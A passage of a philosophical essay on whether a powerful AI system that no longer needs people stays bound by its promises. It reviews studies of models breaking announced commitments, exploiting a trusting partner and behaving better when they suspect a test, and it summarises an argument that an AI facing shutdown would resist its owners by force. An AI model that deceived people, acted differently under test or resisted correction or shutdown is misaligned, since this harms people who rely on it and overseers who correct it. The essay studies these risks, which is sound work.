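|---|---|
| A single round | 0.07 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A new partner each round, with a record of that partner's recent play | 0.32 |
| The same, with records of the partner's earlier partners as well | 0.23 |
| A mediator that can play on the models' behalf | 0.70 |
| Contracts with enforceable payments | 0.80 |

In single rounds, the newer models nearly always defected, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. One of the games, a trust game, resembles the town's position after it scrapped the valves. One player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns or keep them. But the two choose at the same moment, so the second player never decides whether to keep the returns knowing that the first has already invested.

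The shared records that Railton relies on increased these models' cooperation much less than meeting the same partner again did. The models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Perhaps a simpler record, such as a ride-hailing app's rating, would have worked better, since adding more history reduced cooperation.

Contracts worked best, but they worked by changing the payoffs. A model that would have to compensate its partner for defecting may no longer gain by it, so cooperating under a contract doesn't show that the model would keep an agreement against its own interest. This resembles Hobbes's solution, which depends on a power that can enforce the agreement on both sides. If no such power could control the town's system, the score for a single round would be more relevant than the score under contracts.

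Tewolde and colleagues also found that the models cooperated about as much in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the chance of another round was 0.7 as when it was 0.9. With the payoffs in that game, cooperation is worth sustaining whenever the chance is at least 0.5, so a model that calculated perfectly could have behaved the same way at both values. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models took future rounds into account. A chance of 0.3 would have tested this better.

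The researchers had told the models to maximize their own points, so a model that defected was also following instructions. The results are better evidence of how well these models pursue a selfish goal than of what they would do without one.

### Playing with people

Most of these experiments pit models against each other or against programs. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 180 people played the prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2 and another 54 played with each other. Each person played seven games for real money, and every round had an 80% chance of leading to another. Some of those playing GPT-5.2 could chat with it before every round, others only before the first round of each game, and others not at all.

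GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of the games, and the human player defected first in nearly all of those. GPT-5.2 then retaliated for 2.4 rounds on average. A single conversation before the game raised people's cooperation from 49% to 84%.

GPT-5.2 behaved much like Railton's reasonable agent, since it went first without a guarantee and rarely betrayed anyone. But a selfish agent would also have had good reason to do this, because with these payoffs cooperation is worth sustaining if the chance of another round is above 0.35, and here it was 0.8. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models that defected in the single-round games run by Tewolde and colleagues. The instructions differed between the two studies, so the comparison is rough, but together the results fit a system that cooperates when further rounds are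 likely.

Anwar and Georgalos report that players kept 94 to 98% of their promises to cooperate. That figure combines promises made by people and by GPT-5.2, so it doesn't measure how often the model kept its own. The experiment also used only one model and one fixed set of instructions.

People who talked with the AI before every round seemed to become less cautious with it. The researchers estimate that 40% of them cooperated regardless of what it did, compared with 15% of those who talked to another person, but cooperation broke down in so few games that the two groups are hard to tell apart.

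### Saying one thing and doing another

In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language models share a resource such as a lake full of fish. Most of the models they tested used up the resource. More recently, researchers have added public announcements to similar games so they can compare a model's statements with its actions.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six one-round games. They told each model that it had publicly announced an action, then asked what it would actually do. They counted the most common of five answers in each scenario, and by that measure the models departed from the announcement 57% of the time. The models did so in 73% of cases where they could profit without hurting the group, and in 38% of cases where they could profit at the group's expense. Most of the models seldom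 mentioned in their reasoning that they were going back on the announcement.

However, these models hadn't made the announcements themselves, and they had instructions to maximize their payout. Someone who is only told that he has promised something could fairly deny that he is bound by it.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 write their own announcements in a later experiment, *When Agents Lie*. In each of ten rounds, five players wrote private plans, announced their moves in turn, and then chose in secret. The researchers ran each of 126 combinations of models and games 20 times. In single-model groups, the rate at which players departed from their announcements varied widely by game, from 0 to 62% for Claude, from 10 to 99% for Llama and from 15 to 97% for GPT-5.2.

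In one game, five diners split a bill equally. If all order the cheap dish, each gets 3, and if all order the expensive one, each gets 2. But a diner gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish, whatever the others do, because the others pay most of the extra cost. GPT-5.2 players announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one in nearly every round, and they had usually written in their private plans that they would.

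Llama players departed from their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left everybody better off. A high rate of departures can therefore mean betrayal or harmless confusion. The same ambiguity arises in the fishing game, where each of five players takes up to five fish and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds fifteen. Claude players departed from their announcements 95% of the time in the first round and 41% in the last, but these rates would also count a player who announced four fish and took three, which helps keep the total within the limit.

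Low rates can be just as misleading. Claude's perfect record came in a game where the reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes. If all the players announce the same effort, none of them gains by doing less, so keeping one's word is also the selfish choice. When Shi and colleagues put Claude and GPT-5.2 in the same dining group, both at first announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they honestly announced the expensive dish. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but nobody was better off, because they were still ordering the same dish.

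These announcements were probably not promises, because every player knew that the others would choose after hearing them, much as poker players know that others may bluff. The system's written promise to the town was different, because the council had asked for an assurance and acted on it. A model can also break a promise without intending to cheat. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that a model cannot keep, such as a promise to remember something when its operator has given it no lasting memory.

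### A partner that keeps trusting

Shi and colleagues also put a single Llama player at a table with four others. The others announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, while Llama tended to believe them and order the cheap one. With four GPT-5.2 players, Llama earned 0.82 a round and the others earned 2.37 each. With four Claude players, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. The gap lasted all ten rounds. Llama could have protected itself by ordering the expensive dish, but it trusted the others, and they kept taking advantage of that.

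The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, cooperated in 57% of Affonso's last rounds. The two studies used different games and different prompts. Affonso gave the models the rules, the history and a question, whereas Shi and colleagues also told them to maximize their outcome. Whatever explains the difference in behavior, nobody could have predicted from Affonso's results how this model would treat a trusting partner. These results give little reason to think that any current model is consistent enough to be one of Gauthier's constrained maximizers.

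An experiment closer to the town's case would give the model the payoffs of a system with its own generators. The other player would do its share first, relying on the model's promise, and would then have no way to retaliate. The researchers would tell the model that its partner was a person in half the runs and an AI system in the other half. None of these studies did this, so they don't show whether a model that treats people well would still do so once it was much stronger than they were.

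### Behaviour copied from human text

Language models learn from human writing, but imitation probably doesn't fully explain their cooperation, because models that only imitated people should cooperate about as often as people do. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, ran 100-round games with five small open models, and all five cooperated at a different rate from people. In Affonso's experiments, models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, while people cooperate about 37% of the time in single rounds. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so differences this large probably come from the training that each developer adds afterwards.

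A model could also be recalling what textbooks say about a famous game. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it appears so often in training data. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that cooperated more when the end of the game was uncertain than when it was known. A model that was working out the consequences should also have cooperated less in a known last round, but this one didn't. It seems to have learned only that uncertain endings are associated with cooperation.

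Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that similar behaviour doesn't have to come from similar thinking. A model that cooperates as a person would may therefore not understand what it is doing. But learning to cooperate by imitation doesn't rule out having duties, just as learning it through a good upbringing doesn't rule them out for a person.

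The more practical worry is that imitation may fail where a model has few examples to imitate. People have written a great deal about keeping promises to neighbours they will need again. They have written much less about honest agents that don't need anyone else, and many of their stories show machines turning against their makers. A model that had only copied its good behaviour might have no reliable pattern to follow once it no longer needed people.

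### Behaviour in a suspected test

A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Both Akata and colleagues and Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters, but a model that has read about the prisoner's dilemma could still recognize it from the payoffs. Some models do respond to scrutiny, as Mythos 5 did in the cybersecurity test that Fourie describes.

A model that suspects it is being tested could look much more trustworthy than it is. Suppose a model always keeps its word when it suspects a test, and keeps it 20% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of laboratory trials, it will keep its word 92% of the time in the laboratory. If it suspects a test only 10% of the time in ordinary use, it will keep its word 28% of the time there.

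Some of the worst figures in these experiments, on the other hand, could exaggerate how badly the models would treat people who were really relying on them. Shi and colleagues told their models that they were in a strategic game. A model that accepts this may treat deceiving the other players as harmless, but it might still keep promises outside the game, as a person who bluffs at cards might.

Researchers can make their tests look more like ordinary work by using real documents and long tasks, and they can compare the results with records of actual use. But those records have a similar weakness if the system behaves well because someone might be checking.

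## Whether duties survive a large difference in power

In nearly all of those games, each player could hurt the other by defecting. The town can no longer do that to its water system. The system has generators and repair robots, the townspeople have scrapped their valves, and if the system sends the water elsewhere, they can only complain. According to an old argument, duties of justice hold only between parties of roughly equal power, so none apply here. If that is right, the system's promise stopped binding it just when the town became completely dependent on it.

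### Melos and irresistible power

In 416 BC, Athens sent a fleet to Melos, a small island that had tried to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta, and demanded that the islanders submit. Thucydides recounts the negotiations in his *History of the Peloponnesian War*. The Athenian envoys don't argue that they have a right to their empire or that the Melians have wronged them. They say that questions of right arise only between sides of about equal strength, and that otherwise, in Richard Crawley's translation, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians refused, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

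The Athenian envoys were describing how states behave, which doesn't show that Athens did no wrong. A burglar who truthfully tells a householder that there are no police within fifty miles still does wrong by robbing him. The Melians replied that Athens had an interest in letting people in danger appeal to fairness, since it might be defeated one day. Athens did lose the war twelve years later. The Melians' argument gives a strong party a prudential reason for restraint if it might ever meet someone stronger, but it doesn't show that the strong owe the weak anything.

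Hobbes goes further than the envoys and claims that enough power gives its holder a right to rule. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, he asks what gives God the right to rule people and make them suffer. He rejects the answer that God created them and they should be grateful. His own argument goes roughly like this:

1. By nature, everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else.
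2. Nobody is strong enough to enforce that right, so for their own safety people give it up and set up a government.
3. Someone with irresistible power would have had no such reason to give it up.
4. So anyone with irresistible power keeps the right to rule, and God has irresistible power.

Hobbes finds the same reasoning in the Book of Job. When Job protests that he is innocent, God asks where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth, and doesn't accuse him of anything.

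An AI system that nobody could resist would seem to fit step 3. People couldn't object that it should obey them because they built it, since Hobbes denies that God's right to rule comes from having created anyone. But the argument doesn't fit the town's system. Hobbes's all-powerful ruler keeps a right that it never gave up, whereas the system promised away its right to use the water for other things in the sixth year, when the council could still have replaced it. Hobbes doesn't include growing stronger afterwards among the ways a covenant can end.

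An AI system could also be stronger than all of humanity without being irresistible, since other systems might be about as strong. Each system would then have Hobbes's reason to make peace with the others, but they wouldn't have to include people in the agreement.

### Hume's weaker creatures

In section 3 of the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines a rational species that lives among us but is so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thinks the "laws of humanity" would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that we wouldn't "lie under any restraint of justice with regard to them". They would have no property rights against us and would keep their possessions only as long as we let them.

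If the townspeople were in the creatures' place and the water system in ours, the system would have to treat them gently, but it wouldn't owe them the water. Its promise wouldn't help them, because Hume counts keeping promises among the rules of justice. He thinks those rules bind people only while they are useful, and that they would be useless between such unequal parties.

But it isn't clear to whom they would be useless. Hume says that no inconvenience results from using a power so firmly established, which is true only if we ignore the creatures. A rule that let them keep their food would be very useful to them. Hume traces justice to *public* utility, so he has to explain why the creatures aren't part of the public. He says that absolute command and servile obedience don't make a society. That makes the creatures' claims depend on how the strong have chosen to treat them, since there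 might have been a society if the strong had respected their possessions from the start. The town and its system worked together for years on written terms, which looks much more like a society than like command and obedience.

A follower of Hume could also defend the promise itself. Promises are useful because they still hold when the promiser would rather do something else. If a promise lapsed once the promiser was strong enough to break it safely, weak people could never rely on a promise from anyone growing stronger, and the council would have had no reason to ask for an assurance. Promising is therefore more useful without that exception, at least if the townspeople's good still counts as part of the public good.

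Hume also discusses two real cases. In one, he says that Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of the Americas "tempted us to imagine" that the relationship was like that between humans and animals, and so to abandon justice and even humanity in treating them. This wording suggests that he thought the Europeans were wrong. But *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (Sugden 2019) points out that it is difficult to know how Hume would show that their conduct was unjust as well as inhumane. Perhaps Hume thought they had exaggerated the difference in power. A powerful AI system could make the same mistake about people, and nobody would be in a position to correct it.

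Hume's other case is women, whom men in many countries had reduced to something like slavery. He says that men were strong enough to maintain this tyranny if they stayed united, but that women could usually "break the confederacy" by winning some men over. People who faced many powerful AI systems might likewise keep some protection if a few of those systems took their side.

### What the laws of humanity would give the town

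Sugden argues that duties of humanity needn't be weaker than duties of justice. He draws on Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, in which a rich man has a moral obligation to give some of his surplus to people in need. Sugden thinks it safe to assume that Hume considered a father's duty to look after his children as strict as the duty to repay a debt. The two kinds of duty differ in the feelings behind them. Sympathy moves us directly to feed a hungry child, but we approve of repaying a rich miser only because we see the value of a general rule about debts.

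If the system had ordinary human sympathies, the townspeople might do fairly well, but they would have no claim to any particular supply. The system could give them enough to live on and let their gardens die, or move them all to another valley, as long as it did so kindly. If it owed them a duty of justice, they could insist on what it had promised.

They would also depend entirely on the AI system having those sympathies. Hume describes our compassion and kindness as the only check on what we do to the creatures. An AI system would have neither unless its training had produced them.

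### The circumstances of justice

Philosophers use the term "circumstances of justice" for the conditions that must hold for justice to apply. Hume identifies them by imagining cases where they are missing. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would need property. If everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, nobody would need promises, because people would already want to help. And if there were far too little for everyone, as after a shipwreck, people would be permitted to seize what they needed to survive.

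Hume's last example is the closest to a self-sufficient AI system. It is a being that can survive and reproduce on its own, loves only itself and has no dealings with anyone. Hume thinks such a being would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. It would always put itself first, because restraint towards others would do it no good.

John Rawls adopted much of this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His conditions, as explained in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan 2022), include that people live in the same territory at the same time, have roughly similar needs and interests, have limited knowledge and judgment, and are similar enough in power that nobody can dominate the rest. The table applies both philosophers' conditions to people and an AI system that is far stronger than they are and doesn't need them.

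| Condition | People and a much stronger, self-sufficient AI system |
|---|---|
| Moderate scarcity | Holds while both want the same land, water or electricity |
| Limited generosity | Depends on what training has made the system care about |
| Rough equality of power | Fails |
| Need for each other | Fails on the system's side |
| A shared territory | Holds at first, but the system could spread or move |
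| Similar needs and interests | Holds for energy and materials, but for little else |
| Limited knowledge and judgment | Holds for both, though much less for the system |

Hume uses water as one of his examples of scarcity. Where water is plentiful, he says, nobody owns it and nobody can act unjustly by using a lot. But he adds that some countries may have property in water and none in land, because land is plentiful there and water is hard to find. The town's system has another use for the water, so there isn't enough for everyone, and the scarcity condition holds.

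The condition of limited generosity could fail if a system were too generous or not generous at all. A system that cared as much about the townspeople as about its other goals would probably keep the water on without a promise, so they would have little need for justice. If it cared nothing for them, it would be more like Hume's solitary being.

It is harder to say how unequal the parties must be before justice lapses. Hobbes argues in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* that people are equal enough because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a trick or with the help of others. Even a king is vulnerable when he sleeps, but an AI system with copies in many data centres is much harder to kill. Still, people who could cut cables or block roads would not be as powerless as Hume's creatures, who are incapable of *all* resistance. On a strict reading of Hume, the system might therefore still owe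 them justice. That would mean the town gave up some of its moral claims, as well as its backup, when it scrapped its valves.

The need for similar interests raises a different problem. AI persons, if there ever are any, might be so unlike humans that the two couldn't live peacefully in the same territory, even if each accepted that the other mattered morally. Both might want every river and power station, and have almost nothing to offer each other.

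### Those who cannot contribute

Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual advantage leaves some people out. In *Morals by Agreement*, as quoted by Sugden, he lists animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities among those who fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He knew that many readers would find this unacceptable. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) quotes his reply that we should trust the theory over our intuitions if morality is to be part of rational choice.

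Gauthier also compares humans with horses, which people benefit from but don't cooperate with. When two parties are that unequal, he says, the stronger may gain most by coercing the weaker, and his theory gives the stronger party no reason not to. He was thinking of humans as the stronger party, but his argument would apply equally to an AI system much stronger than humans.

Gauthier concludes from a tale of masters and slaves that people have no reason to keep a bargain that began in coercion once the coercion stops. The masters keep their slaves at work by force, until one master points out that force is expensive. If the slaves agreed to serve willingly, the masters could do away with the whips and chains, and both sides would be better off. The masters agree and free the slaves, who then see no reason to go on serving, since the bargain had appealed to them only because of the whips.

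This helps the weak only if the strong want their willing service and find it hard to force them. Gauthier's masters needed the slaves' labour, but an AI system with repair robots doesn't need the townspeople's, so it has no reason to offer them a bargain.

Several philosophers think that a theory with these results can't be a theory of justice. Brian Barry argued in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that justice is especially relevant when power is very unequal, and that telling the victims of conquest that justice doesn't apply to them adds an insult to the harm they have suffered. Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that social contract theories confuse who makes the rules with whom the rules are for. A law can protect an infant who couldn't help write it. Similarly, people who couldn't follow a negotiation among powerful AI systems might still have claims that the negotiators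 ought to respect.

Allen Buchanan, in "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990), contrasts theories that give claims of justice only to those who contribute with theories that base such claims on individuals' own characteristics. He also points out that a person's ability to contribute depends partly on how other people have arranged things. Suppose a town's plumbers could once repair its water network, but an AI system has rebuilt it so that only robots can reach the pipes. The system could hardly justify owing the plumbers nothing on the grounds that they can no longer contribute.

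Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, considers a similar point about disability. Someone who can't walk is much less disabled in a place with plenty of ramps. But she notes that self-interested agents would pay for the ramps only if they expected to gain more than the ramps cost. By the same reasoning, the system would redesign the network for human plumbers only if their work was worth the expense.

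The criticism also applies to Rawls. He didn't base justice on bargaining power, but he set aside permanent and severe disabilities when he worked out his principles. The philosopher Clark Wolf objects that using Hume's conditions to frame the choice of principles leaves out people who need lifelong care, and so gives their claim to care a much lower priority.

Sugden's answer for Hume is that the vulnerable are owed help as a matter of humanity, and that it doesn't much matter whether we also call it justice. This seems reasonable for a society of people, most of whom feel sympathy, but it is much less reassuring when the stronger party may feel none.

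### A convention that protects the weak

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) defends mutual advantage theory against these critics. He says they assume a "Contribution Requirement", under which only those who contribute to the gains from cooperation are owed a share of them. He thinks the theory can drop this requirement and deny a share to people who could contribute but refuse, without denying one to people who can't contribute.

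He supports this with a game, which he restated in his 2019 book *Strategic Justice*. Eriksson describes this later version. Members of a community meet in pairs, with a new partner each round and no known last round. Their roles are random. A provider has something to divide with its partner. An active recipient can accept the offered share, or reject it and destroy the whole good. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider could safely keep everything.

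Everyone in the game is helpless some of the time, so they all do better if providers always give half than if providers share only with partners who can retaliate. To stop providers from cheating the helpless, the members keep track of who is guilty. A provider who gives an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty. Other providers then give the guilty member nothing, and active recipients reject even its generous offers, so the victim never has to retaliate.

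Vanderschraaf concludes that such a society can protect even people who will never be able to contribute. He thinks the real danger for mutual advantage theory is that it may include too many beings, since it might also require people to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals.

Sugden describes a simpler version, based on the collections that British workers once held for sick colleagues. Suppose a group has ten members, two of whom can never contribute. In each round, one member chosen at random falls sick, and every able colleague can give up 1 unit to give the sick member 3. An able member then has a one-in-ten chance of receiving 21 units from the seven other able members, an average of 2.1 units a round. If the group helps everyone, that member gives up 1 unit in nine rounds out of ten, leaving an average gain of 1.2 units a round.

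| Rule | Average gain per round for an able member | Average gain per round for a member who can never contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody helps | 0 | 0 |
| The group helps only members who can contribute | 1.4 | 0 |
| The group helps everyone | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The last rule can be stable. An able member who refuses to help someone entitled to it loses the right to be helped until they next contribute. Refusing saves 1, but there is a one-in-ten chance of falling sick in the next round and missing out on 21. So even a selfish member does better to help if there is at least an even chance of another round.

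But Eriksson's main objection is that able members would do still better under the second rule. If they can tell who will never be able to contribute, self-interested members would rather leave those people out and get 1.4. The right punishments can make almost any rule stable, so a rule's stability doesn't explain why selfish people would choose it.

Vanderschraaf examined a provider whose partners are always inactive. Eriksson reports that even this provider gains from sharing with everyone, as long as it is itself inactive more than 29.29% of the time. She replies that the critics are worried about people who are inactive nearly all the time, so what matters is how the others would treat someone in that position.

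Van Schoelandt separates three possible objections to mutual advantage theory: that it can't protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first, because one example is enough to show that protection is possible. Van Schoelandt concedes that there is no guarantee, and thinks the likelihood of protection depends on conditions that researchers still need to study.

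Van Schoelandt also mentions that the vulnerable might receive the benefits of justice without being owed them. An able member who refuses to pay for a helpless colleague breaks a rule that the other able members rely on, but doesn't necessarily wrong the colleague. If AI systems protected people only because of a convention among themselves, they might owe that protection to each other rather than to the people. A system that broke the convention would then owe an apology to the other systems, even if the breach had left people without water.

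### If the strong never need help

If an AI system that never falls sick replaced one of the able members, it would contribute 1 in every round and never get anything back. Losing the right to receive help wouldn't matter to it, so the group would have no way to make it contribute. The convention relies on everyone sometimes being helpless, which isn't the case when the strong never need help.

The scheme could be worthwhile for the system even if it rarely needed help. With seven able colleagues, it would receive 21 whenever it fell sick and give up 1 in every other round, so it would break even if it fell sick in one round out of 22. A system that couldn't rule out a rare disaster that only people could repair might therefore have a selfish reason to stay in. Even then, it would do better under a rule that left out the two members who can't contribute.

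In Vanderschraaf's version, active recipients can also punish a guilty provider by destroying what it has produced. This would still work against a self-sufficient system if people could damage its generators. People would then be protected by their ability to do damage, which is a poor basis for justice. Van Schoelandt quotes Rawls's remark that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". Relying on threats would also give people a reason to stay dangerous, and the system a reason to disarm them.

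Eriksson considers other ways vulnerable people might count as contributors. They might contribute by obeying the law, but nobody has a selfish reason to reward restraint in people who couldn't do much harm anyway. They might also give love and care to those who provide for them. Eriksson finds this unattractive because their survival would depend on making a provider feel loved, while the provider could mistreat them without losing anything. A town would be in much the same position if the system supplied its water only in return for good company.

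Sugden suggests a more promising route, based more on habit and sympathy than on advantage. Once people are used to the rule that everyone who is well should contribute, they can easily come to accept that everyone who is well should contribute *if they can*. They would then think it inhumane to exclude a colleague who can't. An AI system trained on human writing might well learn the second rule, since people state it so often. But the system could still drop the rule if it found that it had nothing to gain from it, and the experiments so far haven't tested this.

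### Arvan on human-like AI

Arvan applies the circumstances of justice to AI. He considers systems that understand morality much as humans do and have a similar moral psychology, including selfishness and weakness of will, but may have far greater abilities. Like people, they would be tempted to abuse their power. He thinks they would also plausibly be persons with moral claims, so people would have no right simply to dominate them. His "New Control Problem" is how to ensure that neither side has more control over the other than it should.

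Human societies are often unjust, but Arvan argues that dictatorships tend to fall in the long run because no human being is vastly superior to the rest. AI systems could be vastly superior to humans, since they might predict and manipulate human behaviour and could move around the world electronically. If people kept them in check with an off-switch, people would instead be tempted to harm the systems, because they could do so without fear of being harmed in return.

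Arvan considers four remedies and has doubts about all of them. Engineers could give both humans and AI systems implants that make them treat each other fairly, but most people would probably refuse. Developers could limit the systems' abilities, though it may be unjust to decide how capable another person is allowed to be. People could enhance their own abilities to keep up, which might start an arms race, or keep the systems under constant surveillance, which may also be unjust.

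His objections to limits and surveillance depend on AI systems being persons, so someone who doubts that they are has much less reason to reject these remedies. The town could have imposed limits by keeping control of the valves or making sure the system always needed the town for electricity, but it would have had to do so while it was still strong enough to insist.

Arvan's pessimism also depends on AI systems being selfish in the way people are. A large difference in power doesn't always lead to abuse. Parents have almost complete power over a newborn baby, and most use it to look after the baby. If developers could give AI systems a similar concern for people, inequality would be less dangerous, though people still couldn't protect themselves if that concern disappeared.

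Arvan's conclusion also differs from Hume's. Hume says that without the right circumstances the obligation of justice is suspended, so the strong do no injustice. Arvan thinks that without them it may be impossible to give the stronger side an incentive to behave justly, but he still calls it unjust for either side to enslave or exterminate the other. On his view, the townspeople have good reason to fear the system, and they would also have a justified complaint if it cut off their water.

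Arvan's position seems better, at least where there has been a promise. If a man borrows money from his neighbour and later seizes control of the country, the neighbour will probably never be repaid, but few people would say that the man no longer owes the money. Hume's argument is harder to answer when the two sides have never dealt with each other, because any duty to the weak must then rest on something other than a promise or past service. *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights* draws on Kant and Scanlon as well as on Hume and Railton's version of Hobbes. On Kantian and contractualist views, people can have claims on a much stronger being even if they could never resist it or do anything for it.

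## Whether a system that can do well without humans gains by keeping them

A fully self-sufficient AI system would lose nothing if every human being vanished overnight. But a system that wanted people's land or electricity would have to take it from them, which could use a lot of resources and might fail. A system that could merely survive without people might also do better by trading with them. Either fact would give it a self-interested reason to leave people alone, but not a moral duty to do so.

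### A conflict without contracts

An AI system is legally the property of the company that made it, which may switch it off or retrain it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this will be dangerous once AI systems can make long-term plans in pursuit of goals that people don't share. If a system shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the owner will want the replacement. A capable system then has reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals if it is switched off. The police and the army would take the owner's side, so the system has reason to act against them too.

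Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can either attack the other or ignore it. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

These are the payoffs from the town's dilemma multiplied by 1,000, so both sides attack. They are based on the assumptions that attacking is better than being attacked while defending, and that war is most destructive when both sides attack.

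Threats of punishment won't change this, because a system that already expects to be switched off has little more to lose. A law against deleting AI systems wouldn't reliably help either. Suppose attacking an unprepared opponent is worth 5,000 units of value, and the law lets owners go on exploiting their systems but makes them give 1,500 of those units to the systems. A system that obeyed would get 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. People would get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if attacking an unprepared opponent were worth 3,999, no such law could work. People would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the system from fighting, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If they did leave it alone, it would attack.

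### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue for damage. An AI system might then promise a vaccine in return for computing time. Without enforcement, the deal would be a prisoner's dilemma: each side gets 3 if both keep their word and 1 if both cheat, but if only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. With an enforceable contract, a court would make the cheat pay compensation, leaving each side with 2, so each would do better by keeping the deal and getting 3.

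The other two rights, to own property and to sue, protect the contract. The system's owner could confiscate whatever it earned if it had no right to property, and people could threaten to destroy it to get terms that favored them if it had no right to sue.

The two sides can't simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because the winner of a war would face no court afterwards. The contracts have to work indirectly, by giving each side future trade to lose. At 3 units a trade, 1,667 trades are worth slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful attack, and the game then looks like this:

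| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, people 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The game is now a "stag hunt" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by trading if the other trades, but should attack if it expects to be attacked. How sure a side must be that the other won't attack, for trading to be its better choice, depends on how much lasting trade is worth. If trade is worth 5,100, the side must be at least 91% sure. The threshold falls to 50% if trade is worth 6,000, and to about 17% if it is worth 10,000.

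Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant these rights early, while people could still control the systems instead. People would lose something by giving up that control, so giving it up would be a credible sign that they mean to trade.

They also cite evidence that trade makes peace more likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have had less violence between them. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But all these people had broadly similar abilities, so we can learn little from this evidence about a trading partner that could one day do every job better than humans.

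### Only future trade counts

In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attacker forfeits everything it has earned from trade. In the shortened version in their appendix, each of three rounds of honest trade adds 4 to each side's total, while a successful attack leaves the attacker with a total of 10. After two rounds each side has 8, and a third round of trade would bring it to 12, more than the 10 it would have after attacking. But a real attacker would presumably keep its 8 and finish with 18. An AI system's past earnings therefore give it no reason to hold back, and only the prospect of further trade does.

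The model also leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds were needed, but with enough discounting, no number of rounds is sufficient. If *d* is again how much the next round counts relative to the present one, an endless series of trades worth 3 each has a total value of 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994.

How demanding this condition is depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade every day, the system only has to value next year's trades about 80% as much as today's. If they trade once a year, it has to value a trade a thousand years away more than half as much as one today. Frequent, valuable trade therefore protects humans much better than an occasional deal.

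### Comparative advantage

Salib and Goldstein argue that people would still have something to sell to AI systems that outperform them, because of the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in making a thing if they give up less of other things to make it than others would. Even a party that is worse at every job has a comparative advantage in some of them.

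Suppose that in an hour an AI system can make 100 computer chips or 100 meals, while a person can make 1 chip or 10 meals. To make a meal, the AI gives up one chip it could have made, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. They agree to trade one chip for every two meals. The person spends an hour making 10 meals and trades them for 5 chips, which is 4 more than they could have made in that time. The AI gives 5 chips for meals it would have given up 10 chips to make, so it gains 5 chips.

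Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It might be better than people at maintaining its own computers, yet still pay people to do it so that it could use its computing power to find primes. Because there are infinitely many primes, it would always have a better use for that power than maintenance. The more capable it became, the more primes it would give up for each hour of routine work it did itself.

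But people need food, land and energy to stay alive, and an AI system might have other uses for these. Suppose that for each hour the person works, the AI could have made 20 more chips with the resources that keep the person alive. The AI gains 5 chips from trade but gives up 20, so it ends up with 15 fewer than if it took the resources for itself.

| Cost to the AI of the person's upkeep, per hour worked | AI's gain if it pays half a chip per meal | AI's gain if the person works for nothing |
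|---|---|---|
| 0 chips | 5 | 10 |
| 4 chips | 1 | 6 |
| 8 chips | −3 | 2 |
| 20 chips | −15 | −10 |

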